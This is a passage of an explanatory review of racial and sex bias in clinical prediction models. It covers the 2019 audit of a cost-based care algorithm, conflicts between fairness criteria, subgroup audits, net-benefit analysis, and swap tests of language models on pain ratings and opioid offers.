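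The score could predict cost accurately but misjudge health because the relationship between the two differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Comparing patients with the same specific conditions reduced the difference to $1,144. This is label bias, a difference between label and target that varies systematically by group. Spending on Black patients was also lower for surgery and specialists and higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

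The audit does not establish why hospitals and insurers spent less on equally ill Black patients. Lack of insurance can't be the reason, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that discrimination or distrust may also reduce the care patients receive. They cite an experiment in Oakland in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts cost correctly will rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

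The size of the bias may vary by place. *Health Care Expenditures for Black and White US Adults* (Dean, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied 7,062 adults and found that Black adults' spending was equal to or below White adults' only in areas with racial and economic equity and equitable access to insurance. A developer therefore can't apply the $1,801 from one hospital as a correction elsewhere.

### Why the averages looked reassuring

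The overall figures do not show the problem and, taken alone, might suggest that the program favored Black patients. Their care cost more on average than White patients' care ($8,442 a year against $7,540), and their average score was slightly higher (52nd percentile against 50th). They made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients who qualified automatically.

The averages mislead because Black patients were much sicker, with 1.90 active chronic conditions per patient-year against 1.20. The extra illness raised their costs, while the lower spending at each level of illness reduced them. If every condition adds the same amount, $b$, to a year's cost in dollars, the difference in average cost is

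$$902 = 0.70\,b - 1{,}801, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \approx 3{,}860.$$

At that rate, 0.70 extra conditions should have cost about $2,700 more, but only $902 of this appeared in the bills.

By the same rough calculation, label bias means that a Black patient needs about 0.47 more conditions (1,801 / 3,860) than a White patient to reach the same expected cost, and so a similar score. The observed difference at the 97th percentile was a full condition, so a linear estimate probably understates the gap among the sickest patients. Neither calculation is in the paper, but both use its figures.

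### From 17.7% to 46.5%

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how the gap in health affected who qualified for the program. They compared White patients just above a score threshold with Black patients just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic qualification, the swaps raised the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

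News reports repeated the 46.5%, sometimes as the correct share. Undark's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?* said the high-risk group "should have been 47 percent African American". But the simulation uses the conditions that patients turned out to have that year, which a hospital can't know when it selects patients. It also only replaces White patients with sicker Black patients, so it never replaces a White patient with a sicker White patient or removes a relatively healthy Black patient who is above the threshold.

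If the top 3% of scores qualify, the share of Black patient-years the hospital selects would rise from about 4.5% to 11.7%, and the share of White patient-years would fall from about 2.8% to 1.8%. The simulation measures how far the score departs from health, but it doesn't predict what a better algorithm would do.

### Changing only the label

The researchers' other experiment comes closer to such a prediction. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, again excluding race, and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in their label, which was total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

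| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. Nothing else about the models changed, so the label must have caused the difference. This is the study's strongest causal evidence, and it is also a more realistic guide than the 46.5% figure to what a hospital could achieve.

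Patients chosen by the health model account for a smaller share of total spending than those chosen by the total-cost model, but for almost the same share of avoidable spending (18.2% against 18.7%). Care programs mostly work by preventing emergencies, so avoidable spending is the part they can hope to reduce. Switching to the health model would therefore sacrifice little in potential savings. A model trained on avoidable cost identifies patients with more avoidable spending and more illness than the total-cost model does, so even a hospital that cared only about money had a reason to stop predicting total cost.

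None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the program, and the sickest patients may not benefit most. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* tested this in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Patients made fewer acute care visits when a care program contacted them in order of predicted benefit instead of predicted risk. Ranking by benefit tended to pick people with a new diagnosis or a denied insurance claim, while ranking by risk picked people with several established illnesses. Chronic conditions are a better label than cost for finding sick patients, but a program might do better still by choosing patients by predicted benefit.

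### What doctors did with the scores

A biased score does less damage if doctors notice and correct its mistakes. The hospital gave them a chance to do this by asking them to review every patient above the 55th percentile. The patients who enrolled made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. If the hospital had chosen patients at random within each percentile of the score, keeping each percentile's enrollment rate the same, 18.3% of them would have been Black.

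Obermeyer and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. The apparent correction amounts to about 12 of roughly 1,300 enrolled patient-years and could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83 in the paper's own test). The enrolled patients also weren't noticeably sicker than randomly selected patients would have been. They had 3.3% of all the chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for random selection.

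Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each percentile would have raised the Black share of enrollees to 26.9% and the share of chronic conditions to 6.4%. The records therefore contained useful information that the enrollment decisions didn't reflect. Doctors may have had other good reasons for their choices, such as whether a patient wanted the help. Administrative rules also limited who could enroll, so the result isn't purely a test of the doctors' judgment.

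### The maker's response

The researchers then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients in this dataset had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The paper doesn't give the number of Black patients, so the excess per person is unknown.

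The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined health with cost, keeping the same features and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers report that they are working with the company without pay and hope to include such improvements in a future version.

The company was less accommodating in public. The paper does not name it, but Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* identifies it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Optum welcomed the finding that its model predicted cost well but called the researchers' conclusions "misleading". It said cost was one of many pieces of information used to select patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The enrollment figures offer little support for relying on doctors' knowledge as a safeguard.

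Optum later told Undark that the study described "one health system's incorrect use" of the tool, which it said was meant for modeling future costs and not for helping doctors make care decisions. That claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that the cost model was among the data intended for choosing patients. Optum may have objected mainly to the automatic threshold, but neither statement said so. Obermeyer agreed that the model predicted cost equally well for both groups, but said that everyone knew it was a cost predictor and used it to predict risk anyway.

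The two sides therefore agree on the main numbers but disagree about who was responsible for treating cost as need. The evidence favors Obermeyer's view that the practice was widespread. *Healthcare software algorithms inadvertently infuse racism into care* (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2020) summarizes a STAT News investigation that found similar problems with several algorithms in hospitals across the country.

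New York's health and financial services departments announced investigations of UnitedHealth. In a letter quoted by the Star Tribune (2019), they wrote that the algorithm "appears to inherently prioritize white patients" because it relied on past spending.

### A cost-trained model without the gap

Training a model to predict cost does not always produce a racial gap in health among patients with equal scores. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) checked two cost-prediction models that their own firm, the actuarial company Milliman, sells for use with Medicare patients. The main test compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from the machine-learning model, Black patients had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients 21.7. In 10,000 random resamples of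 the data, the difference never exceeded 5%.

Rode and Leida think their choice of features explains the difference. Unlike Optum's algorithm, the Milliman models do not use past costs, and they make little use of past procedures. This explanation is plausible because a model that uses only age, sex and diagnoses has to give the same score to a Black and a White patient who match on all three, even if the Black patient will receive less care. If the model also uses last year's spending, it can predict lower spending for the patient who spent less that year.

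But Rode and Leida did not train a version that included past costs, so they did not test this explanation. Their data suggest another one. In the age-matched sample, Black and White patients had almost the same number of conditions (9.4 and 9.3), yet Black patients' care cost 7% more ($978 a month against $915). Judged by the number of conditions, cost did not understate Black patients' illness, so a model trained on cost had little label bias to pass on, whatever its features.

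The health measure is also weaker than the one in the 2019 audit. Milliman's software counted conditions from insurance claims, and the researchers had no laboratory results to check the counts against. They acknowledge that the test misses conditions that doctors never recorded. If such conditions were more common among Black patients, those patients could still be sicker than others with the same count.

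### Reanalyses of the 2019 data

Obermeyer and colleagues could not release the patients' records, so they published synthetic records that software had generated to resemble them. Other researchers have used the synthetic records to study label bias. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, for example, examined which features a model trained on biased labels should use.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* repeats the label experiment with 48,784 synthetic patient-years. Its two main models use the same features, but one predicts cost and the other predicts the number of chronic conditions. After the researchers converted the cost predictions into numbers of conditions, the Black–White gap in prediction error was 0.13 conditions for the health model and 0.47 conditions larger than that for the cost model. This supports the original finding about labels, but it is not independent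 evidence because the synthetic records are modeled on the same hospital's patients.

The reanalysis also finds two sources of the gap in the commercial score. The score underestimated illness for both races among patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions. This group included 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones, so Black patients would have been worse off on average even if the score had treated everyone in the group alike. Within the group, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. A developer could reduce the first problem by predicting severe illness better for everyone, but would need to consider how cost and illness differ by race to address the second.

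The cost label also produced a gap by sex, which was not part of the main 2019 analysis. The cost model overestimated women's chronic conditions by 0.73 more than men's, so men tended to be sicker than women with the same prediction. The reanalysis includes no explanation for this, but pregnancy care may contribute, since it costs money without adding a chronic condition. The gap was only 0.11 for the commercial score, and there was none for the health model. A single label can therefore disadvantage both Black patients relative to White patients and men relative to women.

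*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a method that a hospital could use to check whether a label is biased before building a full model, and tests it on the same three labels. The paper reports that 1,024 records, with equal numbers of Black and White patients, were enough to identify the least biased label. Someone must still suggest a better label, and the data must contain it.

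### Cost labels since 2019

Developers have had an alternative to total cost since 2019, but it is unclear how many care programs have adopted one. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, still call predicting medical expenses "a common strategy" for choosing patients, but their source is the 2019 study itself, so the statement is little evidence of current practice. *Challenges in predicting future high-cost patients for care management interventions* describes organizations combining algorithms with past use of care and referrals from clinicians, and reports that little is known about how well these methods work.

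Spending predictions are still used to set payments to health plans. Medicare pays private plans more for members with higher predicted costs, so that plans don't lose money by covering sick people. Cost is much closer to the target here, because the payment is meant to cover the cost of care. But if a group has received too little care in the past, a formula that correctly predicts its spending will give plans no extra money to make up for it.

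Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes how researchers set spending targets they considered fair for different racial and ethnic groups and designed two algorithms to meet them. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) reports on a study that found such changes could reduce disparities without disrupting the payment system. Setting the targets requires a judgment about what Medicare ought to spend on each group, which can't be determined from past bills.

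### The two cases side by side

The fatigue score differs at almost every step from the algorithm audited in the 2019 study, so that study is not enough to show that the score has the same problem. The comparison below is between Black and White patients.

| | 2019 care program | Fatigue score |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Next year's cost | Days the doctor worked in the past week |
| Target | Health need | Doctor's fatigue |
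| Label gap | $902 higher for Black patients overall; $1,801 lower at equal numbers of conditions | About zero |
| Score gap | 2 percentiles higher for Black patients | 0.12 standard deviations higher for Black patients |
| Calibration to the label | Close in both groups | Off in at least one group, by too little to detect |
| Was the target measured? | Largely, through diagnoses and laboratory tests | No |
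| Who could be harmed | Sick Black patients who missed a place | Patients or doctors, depending on the cause of the gap and the use of the score |

The score audited in 2019 followed a faulty label, cost, whereas the fatigue score departs from its label, and Hsu and colleagues treat that departure as information about the doctors. They could be right, because a score that departs from a proxy label can be closer to its target. For example, Milliman's machine-learning model overestimated Black patients' costs by 2% and underestimated White patients' by 3%. If Black patients receive less care than they need, predictions above their actual spending may reflect their health better than the spending does. Rode and Leida could look for evidence of this by counting chronic conditions, but there is no equivalent count for fatigue.

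Without a measure of the target, the standard checks can mislead. The biased 2019 algorithm would have passed a calibration test, but with enough data the fatigue score would fail one, whatever the cause of its gap. Comparing the score gap with the label gap, as Hsu and colleagues do, would not have revealed the problem in 2019 either, because Black patients had both slightly higher scores and higher costs.

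The 2019 remedy does not apply to the fatigue study either. Obermeyer and colleagues could replace cost with a better label because the hospital had already recorded its patients' illnesses. The fatigue study's label has no known racial bias to remove, and measuring fatigue directly would require new data.

The harms are also harder to identify in the fatigue study than in the care program, where Black patients lost places to White patients who were less sick. The fatigue study did not use its score to make decisions, so any harm would depend on how a hospital used it. If managers used it to decide which doctors needed rest, they would flag doctors with many Black and Hispanic patients more often, perhaps wrongly. If they used it to choose notes for a second review, those patients would get more reviews, which could help them if the gap reflects real inattention. Adjusting the score to remove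 the gap would protect the doctors from unfair flags but could take the extra reviews away from patients who need them.

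## Subgroup audits of clinical prediction models

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the 2019 algorithm by comparing its scores with the patients' illnesses rather than with its label. Most audits use only the label. An auditor takes patients whose records were not used in training, splits them by race, sex and age, and compares the scores with the label in each group. The auditor usually checks the AUC, the rate of each kind of error, and calibration.

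*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviews 45 prominent papers on cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, from a search in November 2023. None of them evaluated a fairness metric.

### Three criteria and why they conflict

Two of the three main fairness criteria need a cutoff score above which the model flags a patient; the third, calibration within groups, does not. Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Equalized odds, or equal error rates, requires every group to have the same sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition who are flagged) and the same false positive rate (the share of patients without it who are flagged). Equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds, requires only equal sensitivity.

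These criteria conflict when the groups' true rates differ, as they often do in medicine. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. In its test data, staff admitted 56% of patients aged 65 or older and 31% of younger ones. The example below uses roughly those rates, with staff admitting 56 of 100 older patients and 32 of 100 younger ones, but its other numbers are invented.

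A calibrated score gives every patient either 0.8 or 0.2. It gives 0.8 to 60 older patients and 20 younger ones. In both groups, staff admit 80% of patients who score 0.8 and 20% of those who score 0.2. The table compares three ways of flagging patients and lists the figure for older patients first.

| Rule | Share flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Share of flagged patients admitted |
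|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone who scores 0.8 | 60% / 20% | 86% / 50% | 27% / 6% | 80% / 80% |
| Use another model with equal error rates | 53% / 41% | 75% / 75% | 25% / 25% | 79% / 59% |
| Flag the 40 highest scores in each group | 40% / 40% | 57% / 63% | 18% / 29% | 80% / 50% |

With the calibrated score and a single cutoff, the model misses half of the younger patients who need a bed but only 14% of the older ones. With equal error rates, flagged older patients have a 79% chance of admission and flagged younger patients have a 59% chance, so no single probability is right for both. If the model instead flags the same share of each group, it leaves out 20 older patients with an 80% chance of admission and flags 20 younger ones with a 20% chance.

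Different numbers would not remove the conflict. If a group's true rate is $\pi$, the sensitivity is $a$ and the false positive rate is $b$, then

$$\text{share flagged} = \pi a + (1 - \pi)\,b.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same in two groups but $\pi$ differs, the shares can match only when $a = b$, which means that the flag is unrelated to the condition. The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues covers the related conflict between calibration and balanced scores, which involves no cutoff.

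Whether a good model is calibrated in each group or has equal error rates across groups depends on how the groups differ. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues show this for models that make the best possible use of their inputs. If patients with the same record have the same risk in every group, the best model is calibrated in each group, but its error rates generally differ. If patients with the same outcome have similar records in every group, a model that ignores group membership has equal error rates but is generally miscalibrated.

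The fatigue score fits what Pfohl and colleagues call presentation shift, where the label is equally common in both groups but the inputs differ among people with the same label. Even the best model without access to race may then meet neither criterion.

Pfohl and colleagues also warn against treating equal accuracy as a sign of fairness. Suppose half of group A has a 10% risk of dying and half has a 90% risk, while in group B half has a 40% risk and half has a 60% risk. A model that predicts every patient's true risk exactly has an AUC of 0.90 in group A and 0.60 in group B. Its predictions are equally correct in both groups, but the patients in group B are harder to rank because their risks are closer together.

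### An audit in intensive care

Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, audited a model that predicts death in hospital within 30 days of admission to intensive care. They trained it on records from a Boston hospital and tested it on 9,806 other patients. The audited model, one of several the study compares, does not use race as an input. It uses the structured record (mostly vital signs and laboratory results), machine readings of heart tracings, and embeddings of radiology reports, all from the first six hours.

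| Group | Patients | Died | AUC | Average prediction minus death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,465 | 9.4% | 0.89 | +0.4 points |
| Black | 895 | 7.7% | 0.91 | +2.4 points |
| Hispanic | 348 | 8.1% | 0.88 | +0.7 points |
| Asian | 272 | 12.1% | 0.88 | −1.8 points |
| Other or unknown | 1,826 | 16.7% | 0.91 | −3.0 points |
| Men | 5,555 | 10.2% | 0.90 | −0.2 points |
| Women | 4,251 | 11.1% | 0.89 | 0.0 points |
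| Aged 80 or older | 1,840 | 17.1% | 0.85 | −0.3 points |

The model ranks Black patients by risk at least as accurately as White patients, but it overstates Black patients' risk of death. It predicted about 91 deaths among them, and about 69 occurred. The paper gives no interval for this gap. A standard formula gives a range of about 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points, but the researchers checked 18 subgroups without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated the largest gaps.

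The model understates risk most for patients of other or unknown race. Perhaps staff had less chance to ask about race when a patient arrived close to death, so a missing entry would be a sign of severe illness. The low AUC for the oldest patients may be harmless, since their average prediction is nearly right and their risks may be more alike.

This audit shows very little about bias from text. Only 19.6% of patients had a radiology report on file within six hours, and hiding both the reports and the heart tracings from the model changed its overall AUC by 0.0004. The gap for Black patients therefore comes almost entirely from the structured record. That record also reflects staff behavior. A simple model that used only the number of times staff had measured each quantity, not the results, had an AUC of 0.79.

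### Audits of models that depend on notes

Models that search notes for specific facts are a better test of how text contributes to bias. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* used the language model Llama-3 to find injecting drug use in discharge summaries from an Australian hospital. Sensitivity was 88% for patients under 52 and 54% for older patients (95% interval 33% to 71%), but specificity and predictive values were similar in both groups. Many of the missed cases involved past drug use or indirect wording. Older patients' notes may contain more of both, which would produce the gap even if the model ignored age.

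Differences by race were smaller in *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models*. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of detections that are correct, differed between racial groups by 4.5 percentage points on average and 7.1 at most. In *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies*, a program that extracts facts from cancer notes missed both substance use (P = .02) and the main diagnosis (P = .001) at rates that varied by race.

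Using text can narrow the gaps between demographic groups. In *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025), a model that used only notes had a 12% higher AUC and a 26% smaller equal-opportunity gap than one that used only structured data.

An accurate model can still have large gaps between demographic groups. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compares four models on two collections of records. In one collection, HITGNN had the best AUC across subgroups but also the largest shortfall in selecting Hispanic patients, at 12 percentage points. In the other, it led in every racial group except Asian patients, for whom its AUC was 50%, the same as guessing.

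### Gaps that an audit can miss

A model can pass an audit because of how researchers built and tested it. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, Harris, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a model from the structured records of 6,940 patients. The ratio of observed to predicted events was 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients, which they present as evidence that the model performs equitably.

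The match between average predicted and observed risk in each subgroup was almost guaranteed. The model is an ordinary logistic regression with sex and Black race among its inputs, and the researchers checked the subgroups on the same data they had used to fit it, so the averages for women, men and Black patients had to match. White patients make up most of the remaining patients, so their averages were almost certain to be close. Error measured across the whole range of predictions was somewhat higher for Black patients (0.015) than for the other groups (0.008 to 0.012), a difference the averages did not show.

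A model can also look well calibrated and still fail a different kind of test. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) covers five language models that sort emergency patients by urgency. For DeepSeek-V3.1, men and women at the same urgency level had admission rates within 1.3 percentage points of each other, which tied for the best result. But it also had the strongest bias in one direction of the five models when the researchers changed only the patient's stated sex.

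Audits can also miss large gaps when groups are small. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that warns staff when a child in intensive care is about to deteriorate. The researchers report that it "exhibited fairness" because none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. But its sensitivity was 83% for White children and 57% for Black children (P = .07). The 95% interval for Black children, 33% to 81%, implies only about 16 events, and the data are compatible with either no gap or a very serious one. The researchers would have needed about 45 events in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 26 percentage points.

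In large datasets, even small differences can be statistically significant. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an audit of four models that predict readmission after colorectal cancer surgery, based on 112,077 patients. The AUC and error rates differed significantly by race in all four models, but the models failed the four-fifths rule only for the small "Other" category.

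Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment law, a model fails if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Some auditors now apply the same threshold to sensitivity, where it can be far too lenient. A model with sensitivities of 95% in one group and 80% in another passes, with a ratio of 0.84, although it misses 5% of cases in the first group and 20% in the second. The pediatric model would fail, with a ratio of 0.69, despite its nonsignificant P value.

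Splitting patients by both race and sex makes the groups smaller still. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases* (2026) reports such an audit, in which the intervals for the groups' estimated error rates overlapped too much to distinguish the groups. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) proposes supplementing a small labeled sample with a much larger unlabeled one, because auditors often lack labels.

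### Judging decisions instead of predictions

Whether an error harms a patient depends on what clinicians do with the score. In intensive care, an overstated risk of death might bring a Black patient closer monitoring, or it might make a doctor too pessimistic with the family. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, argue that auditors should therefore compare the results of decisions. They oppose the view that a model is fair if its error rates or other measures of accuracy are equal across groups.

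One example is UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the chance of a urinary tract infection in a young child with a fever. If the chance is at least 2%, it recommends collecting a urine sample by catheter, which is uncomfortable. The original version used race as an input and recommended catheter samples less often for Black children. A 2022 version dropped race and added the duration of the fever and any history of infection.

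The change reduced the racial gap in sensitivity from 44 to 14 percentage points. Among 112 Black children in the test data, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Among 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Anderson and colleagues then calculated each version's expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.950 for both versions. The racial gap in utility shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but this change was not statistically significant (P = .44). They conclude that the new version was fairer in its predictions but not in its outcomes.

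The general argument is persuasive, but this example supports it only weakly. The utilities come from medical bills, so they count a missed infection mainly as the price of another visit and leave out pain and lasting kidney damage. The researchers also tuned the utilities so that using a catheter and not using one are equally good at a 2% risk, so changing the recommendation for a child near that cutoff barely changes the calculated utility.

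The calculation also takes its probabilities of infection from UTICalc itself. If the original version underestimated infections in Black children, the calculation would underestimate the harm of missing those infections. By the paper's formula, the original version gave Black children slightly higher utility than other children, perhaps because it estimated a lower probability of infection for them.

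Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, make a stronger case. They use net benefit, which subtracts the harm of unnecessary treatment from the gain from correct treatment:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{1}{N}\left(TP - \frac{t}{1-t}\,FP\right).$$

Here, $TP$ is the number of people treated correctly, $FP$ is the number treated unnecessarily, $N$ is the size of the group, and $t$ is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. With $t$ set at 15% for a diabetes prevention program, one correct referral offsets about 5.7 unnecessary ones. To compare groups, the researchers multiply the formula's result by the treatment's effectiveness and add the share of people who would have stayed healthy without treatment.

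Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the approach on 477,558 people in the UK Biobank health study. On a scale where 10,000 means that nobody bears the burden of diabetes, the Asian group started at 9,380 and the White group at 9,801. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,435 and 9,808, narrowing the gap by 48. A model without ethnicity underestimated Asian participants' risk and reduced their benefit by 32 points. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but only by making both groups worse off. They call this "levelling down" and see it as the main danger of requiring equality.

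Some choices are harder because programs have limited places. In the same study, the researchers capped lung cancer scans at 3% of people and varied the cutoff for the most deprived fifth. That group's benefit changed by up to 4.2 points per 10,000, while the overall benefit changed by only 0.8. A health service could therefore help the most deprived group considerably while reducing the total benefit only slightly, but the calculation cannot determine whether it should.

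### When the label is wrong

All of these methods, including net benefit, require a record of who had the condition. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors diagnose every case in group A and only 70% of cases in group B, so the recorded rates are 20% and 14%. A model whose predictions average 20% and 14% passes a calibration audit even though it understates the risk in group B, while a model that correctly predicts 20% for both groups fails. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect such errors from the data alone, without knowing how the bias arose.

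The choice of patients can distort the label too. Harris and colleagues kept only patients who had a recorded cardiovascular event within three years or who returned to the health system after that. If 20 of 100 patients in each of two groups have an event, and 60 of the other 80 return in one group but only 30 in the other, the recorded rates are 25% (20 of 80) and 40% (20 of 50). A model could match both recorded rates exactly and still show a difference in risk, even though the true rate is 20% in both groups.

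The intensive care model predicts only death in hospital, so its label may be less safe than it seems. Ismukhamedova and colleagues counted a patient who left alive and died a week later as a survivor. If patients in some groups more often go home or to a hospice to die, this way of counting could create or hide a gap like the one for Black patients.

When a model searches notes for drug use, its labels usually come from a human reader of the same notes, so both the model and the reader miss any use the clinician didn't write down. Diagnosis codes would be a worse label. In *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models*, only 406 of the 690 patients with substance use in their notes had a matching code.

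The 2019 algorithm nearly passes a calibration audit, and the fatigue score would fail one given enough data, but neither result shows how well the score measures its target. Comparing selection rates requires no label, but it doesn't help here. The 2019 algorithm selected Black patients more often than White patients, though not often enough for how sick they were. A cutoff on the fatigue score would probably also flag notes about Black patients more often, and without a measure of fatigue, an auditor couldn't tell whether it flagged too many.

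## Experiments that change only the stated race or sex

In a swap test, the researcher changes only the stated race or sex in a text, for example from "a 45-year-old White man" to "a 45-year-old Black man", and gives both versions to the model. Any consistent difference between the outputs must come from the changed words. An audit by group cannot isolate that effect because it compares different patients, who differ in many ways besides race or sex.

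Researchers usually report the flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose two versions get different answers. It doesn't show which group the flips favor. If 12 of 100 pairs flip, six each way, the flip rate is 12% and neither group is worse off on average. If ten flip one way and two the other, the flip rate is still 12%, but one group gets the favorable answer more often, by 8 percentage points.

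### Random variation

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often this happens when a model makes a series of clinical decisions. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times, unchanged. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time on average, and the rate ranged from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

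Turning off the random choice of words doesn't always make a model give the same answer to the same input. It did for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. A model on a company's servers still gave different answers in 22 of 960 comparisons.

A flip rate of 10% could therefore be entirely noise. Suppose a model recommends an opioid with probability $p$ for one version of a case and $q$ for the other. Two runs of the first version disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the second with probability $2q(1-q)$. One run of each disagrees with probability

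$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2.$$

The expected flip rate is the average noise plus the square of the real effect. If $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.6, noise alone produces a flip rate of 49%, and the 10-point effect raises it to only 50%. In 1,000 pairs, that means about 500 flips instead of 490, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The direction of the flips is much more informative. About 300 would favor the version with the higher probability and 200 the other, and chance alone would almost never produce that split.

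If changing the stated race or sex flips a model's answer no more often than rerunning the same note does, that is not evidence that race or sex has no effect. With enough cases, researchers can test for an average effect by running each version once and comparing the number of flips in each direction. This comparison can miss effects that favor one group in some cases and the other group in the rest, because they can cancel out. Researchers need repeated runs of each version to tell whether race or sex changed the answer in a particular case.

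### Pain ratings and opioids

Early swap tests found clear differences by race. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write ten medical reports for each racial version of 200 published cases. The model projected higher costs for the White patient in 59% of comparisons with a Black patient, and a longer hospital stay in 58.5%. GPT-4 was more even on cost but still tended to predict longer stays for White patients. The study did not swap sex, and both models are long out of date.

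A much larger test, Young and Matthews's *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), found almost no differences. The researchers tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They ran some under several settings, such as with and without extended reasoning, which made 24 configurations. The models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. The researchers had drafted six of the cases with a language model, and a clinician had written the other 50 for an earlier dataset. Not every configuration received the 50.

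The researchers presented each case with a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, whose identity they either stated or suggested with a name. They compared the results for every other identity with those for the White man on the same case. Where the software allowed it, they also gave both versions the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.

None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's 50 cases, the largest difference in pain rating was 0.17 points. Pain ratings for women were not consistently higher or lower than those for men, whether the text stated the patient's identity or only suggested it.

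Six differences remained statistically significant under a weaker correction applied separately within each configuration. In all six, a Black patient got a higher pain rating or more offers of opioids than the White man. The largest difference in offers was 10 percentage points, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning turned on. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's stated race or sex. Across models, the share of responses recommending the high opioid dose for the same White male patients ranged from 6% to 93%.

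The audit provides decent but not conclusive evidence against a large bias in opioid offers. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. A gap that large would have shown up in most of the audit's comparisons, since 229 of the 238 differences in opioid offers on the clinician's cases were equivalent to zero within 10 points. But the clinician chose to offer an opioid in all 50 cases, and 9 of the 17 configurations tested on them offered one to the White man at least 95% of the time. Bias might be more common in borderline cases, where a doctor could reasonably refuse.

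The pain ratings rule out large differences, but not ones as small as the gap in the fatigue score. Ratings in the first part of the study had a standard deviation of about one point, so a gap of 0.12 standard deviations, like the one in the fatigue score, would be about 0.12 points. The researchers treat any difference under one point as equivalent to zero. All but one of the 238 differences on the clinician's cases were equivalent to zero even within a quarter of a point, but a gap of 0.12 points would also fall within that margin.

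Small design choices could have changed the result. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. That test could not have detected bias, because the models were hardly assessing the pain themselves.

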